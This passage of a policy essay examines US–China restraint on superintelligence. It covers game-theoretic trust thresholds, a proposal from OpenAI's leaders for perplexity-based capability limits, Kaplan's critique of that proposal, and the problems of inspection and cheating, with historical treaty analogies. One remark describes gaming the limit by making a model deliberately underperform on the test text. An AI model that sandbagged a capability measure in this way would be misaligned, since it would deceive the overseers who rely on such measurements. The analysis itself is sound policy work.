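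Katzke and Futerman conclude that because a race is so dangerous, states need only moderate confidence in each other and inspections can be far from perfect. But the 1/9 figure also depends on how bad it is to hold back while the other side races, and on how attractive it is to race alone.

| How the government sees it | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back alone | Trust needed |
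|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Being left behind is far worse than a race | 10 | 2 | 1 | −8 | 53% |
| It expects to win a race safely | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 56% |
| It prefers superiority to joint restraint | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |

The second case is awkward for Katzke and Futerman, who describe being at an enemy's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to a state. Their low threshold holds only if a race is nearly as bad. They think it is, for the reasons given above, but a government that disagreed would need much more trust. The third case is probably closer to the US government's view, because the United States is ahead. China is behind, so it has less to hope for from a race and might need less persuading.

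In the last case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman avoid this by assuming, as defensive realists do, that states want security rather than dominance. Mearsheimer's theory implies that a state would choose superiority if it could get it safely. Realists therefore also disagree about which game the United States and China are playing.

Beliefs about safety can turn one game into the other. Suppose a government values safe superiority at 15, joint restraint at 10 and disaster at 0. It prefers joint restraint only if it thinks going ahead alone has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster. In a passage rejecting a pause, Amodei wrote in November that he believes developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A president who shares his optimism may well prefer superiority. The people of both countries might still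 be better off with restraint, since they would share the dangers of a race but gain less power from it than their governments would.

A country can hold back on superintelligence without holding back on technology in general. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can try to stay ahead overall without racing for superintelligence. A modest lead in chips, drones and ordinary AI would be compatible with a deal on the most powerful systems.

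### Limits on the most capable systems

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar restraint for AI companies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

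They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity that no model could go below until its developer had met the safety conditions.

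To a realist, one advantage of the proposal over superiority strategies is that it gives the leader a point at which to stop. If the leader waits at a limit, the follower can catch up, and both end up with models of similar quality. China would have less reason to fear such a rule than a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead. The balance would still favor the United States, because it has about five times as much computing power as China, and a limit on model quality does not restrict how many copies a country can run. The leader could also pull ahead again each time the limit loosened.

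The proposal is far from a treaty. Constantin notes that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is also addressed to companies, and a promise among American companies would not bind the Pentagon or Beijing.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's idea and published Anthropic's own figures on loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but he has doubts about perplexity as a measure. It measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through this second stage, and Kaplan expects a perplexity limit to push companies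 to do so. He also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could appear to be below a limit by making its model predict the test text slightly worse than it could.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests how the choice of limits might matter in an agreement between states. It fixed the total size of the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3. The treaty held for over a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide. But many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw. An AI agreement that set a permanently lower limit for China could cause the same resentment. Beijing would accept an equal limit more readily, but winning support for one in Washington would be much harder.

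### Checking that nobody cheats

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. This could work among American companies. But it is hard to imagine Washington giving Chinese inspectors the same access to Anthropic, or Beijing letting Americans into DeepSeek, because an inspector who can see how a model was trained can also learn how to train one.

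Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose secrets its rival could use. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that the problem is worst for technologies that a country uses throughout its economy and armed forces and whose military and civilian versions look alike.

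Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, so they would limit a treaty to projects at the frontier of general-purpose AI and deal with drones, hacking tools and biological weapons separately. In December 2024 they expected a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and mechanisms built into chips could supply further evidence. They suggested that states keep the data centres for such projects apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

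Two years later their case is weaker. AI companies now use their ordinary commercial models to help build the next ones, so a superintelligence project may look a lot like normal business. Katzke and Futerman also warned that better algorithms could reduce the computing power such a project needed. Kaplan reports that most of the recent growth in what models can do came from algorithmic progress, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss much of this progress. Counting chips would still be useful, since Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

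The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. In a trust dilemma, the main danger is that, without inspections, a state that would rather comply will cheat because it wrongly believes the other side is cheating.

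Inspections can help even if one side would prefer superiority. In the last case in the table, racing alone is worth 12, joint restraint 10 and a race between both sides 1. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it races too, and the cheater gets only 1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is less than 2/11, or about 18%. Deterring a government that valued superiority at 20 would require a chance of about 53%. Imperfect inspections could therefore sustain an agreement between states that fit Mearsheimer's theory, as long as neither valued superiority too highly.

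Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of a new race, and the conflict it could bring, would be enough to enforce a treaty, without a standing plan to bomb illegal data centres. The threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction could also deter cheating. Either way, the other side has to discover the cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

How long that takes depends on what the agreement leaves in place. If both countries stop at a limit but keep all their chips and researchers, either could probably go past it within months, and faster as AI takes over more of the research. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed a similar problem by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium, so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement would need comparable limits on computing power to give inspectors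 time, and the United States would have to apply them to its own data centres as well. The dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in 2026 has not addressed such limits.
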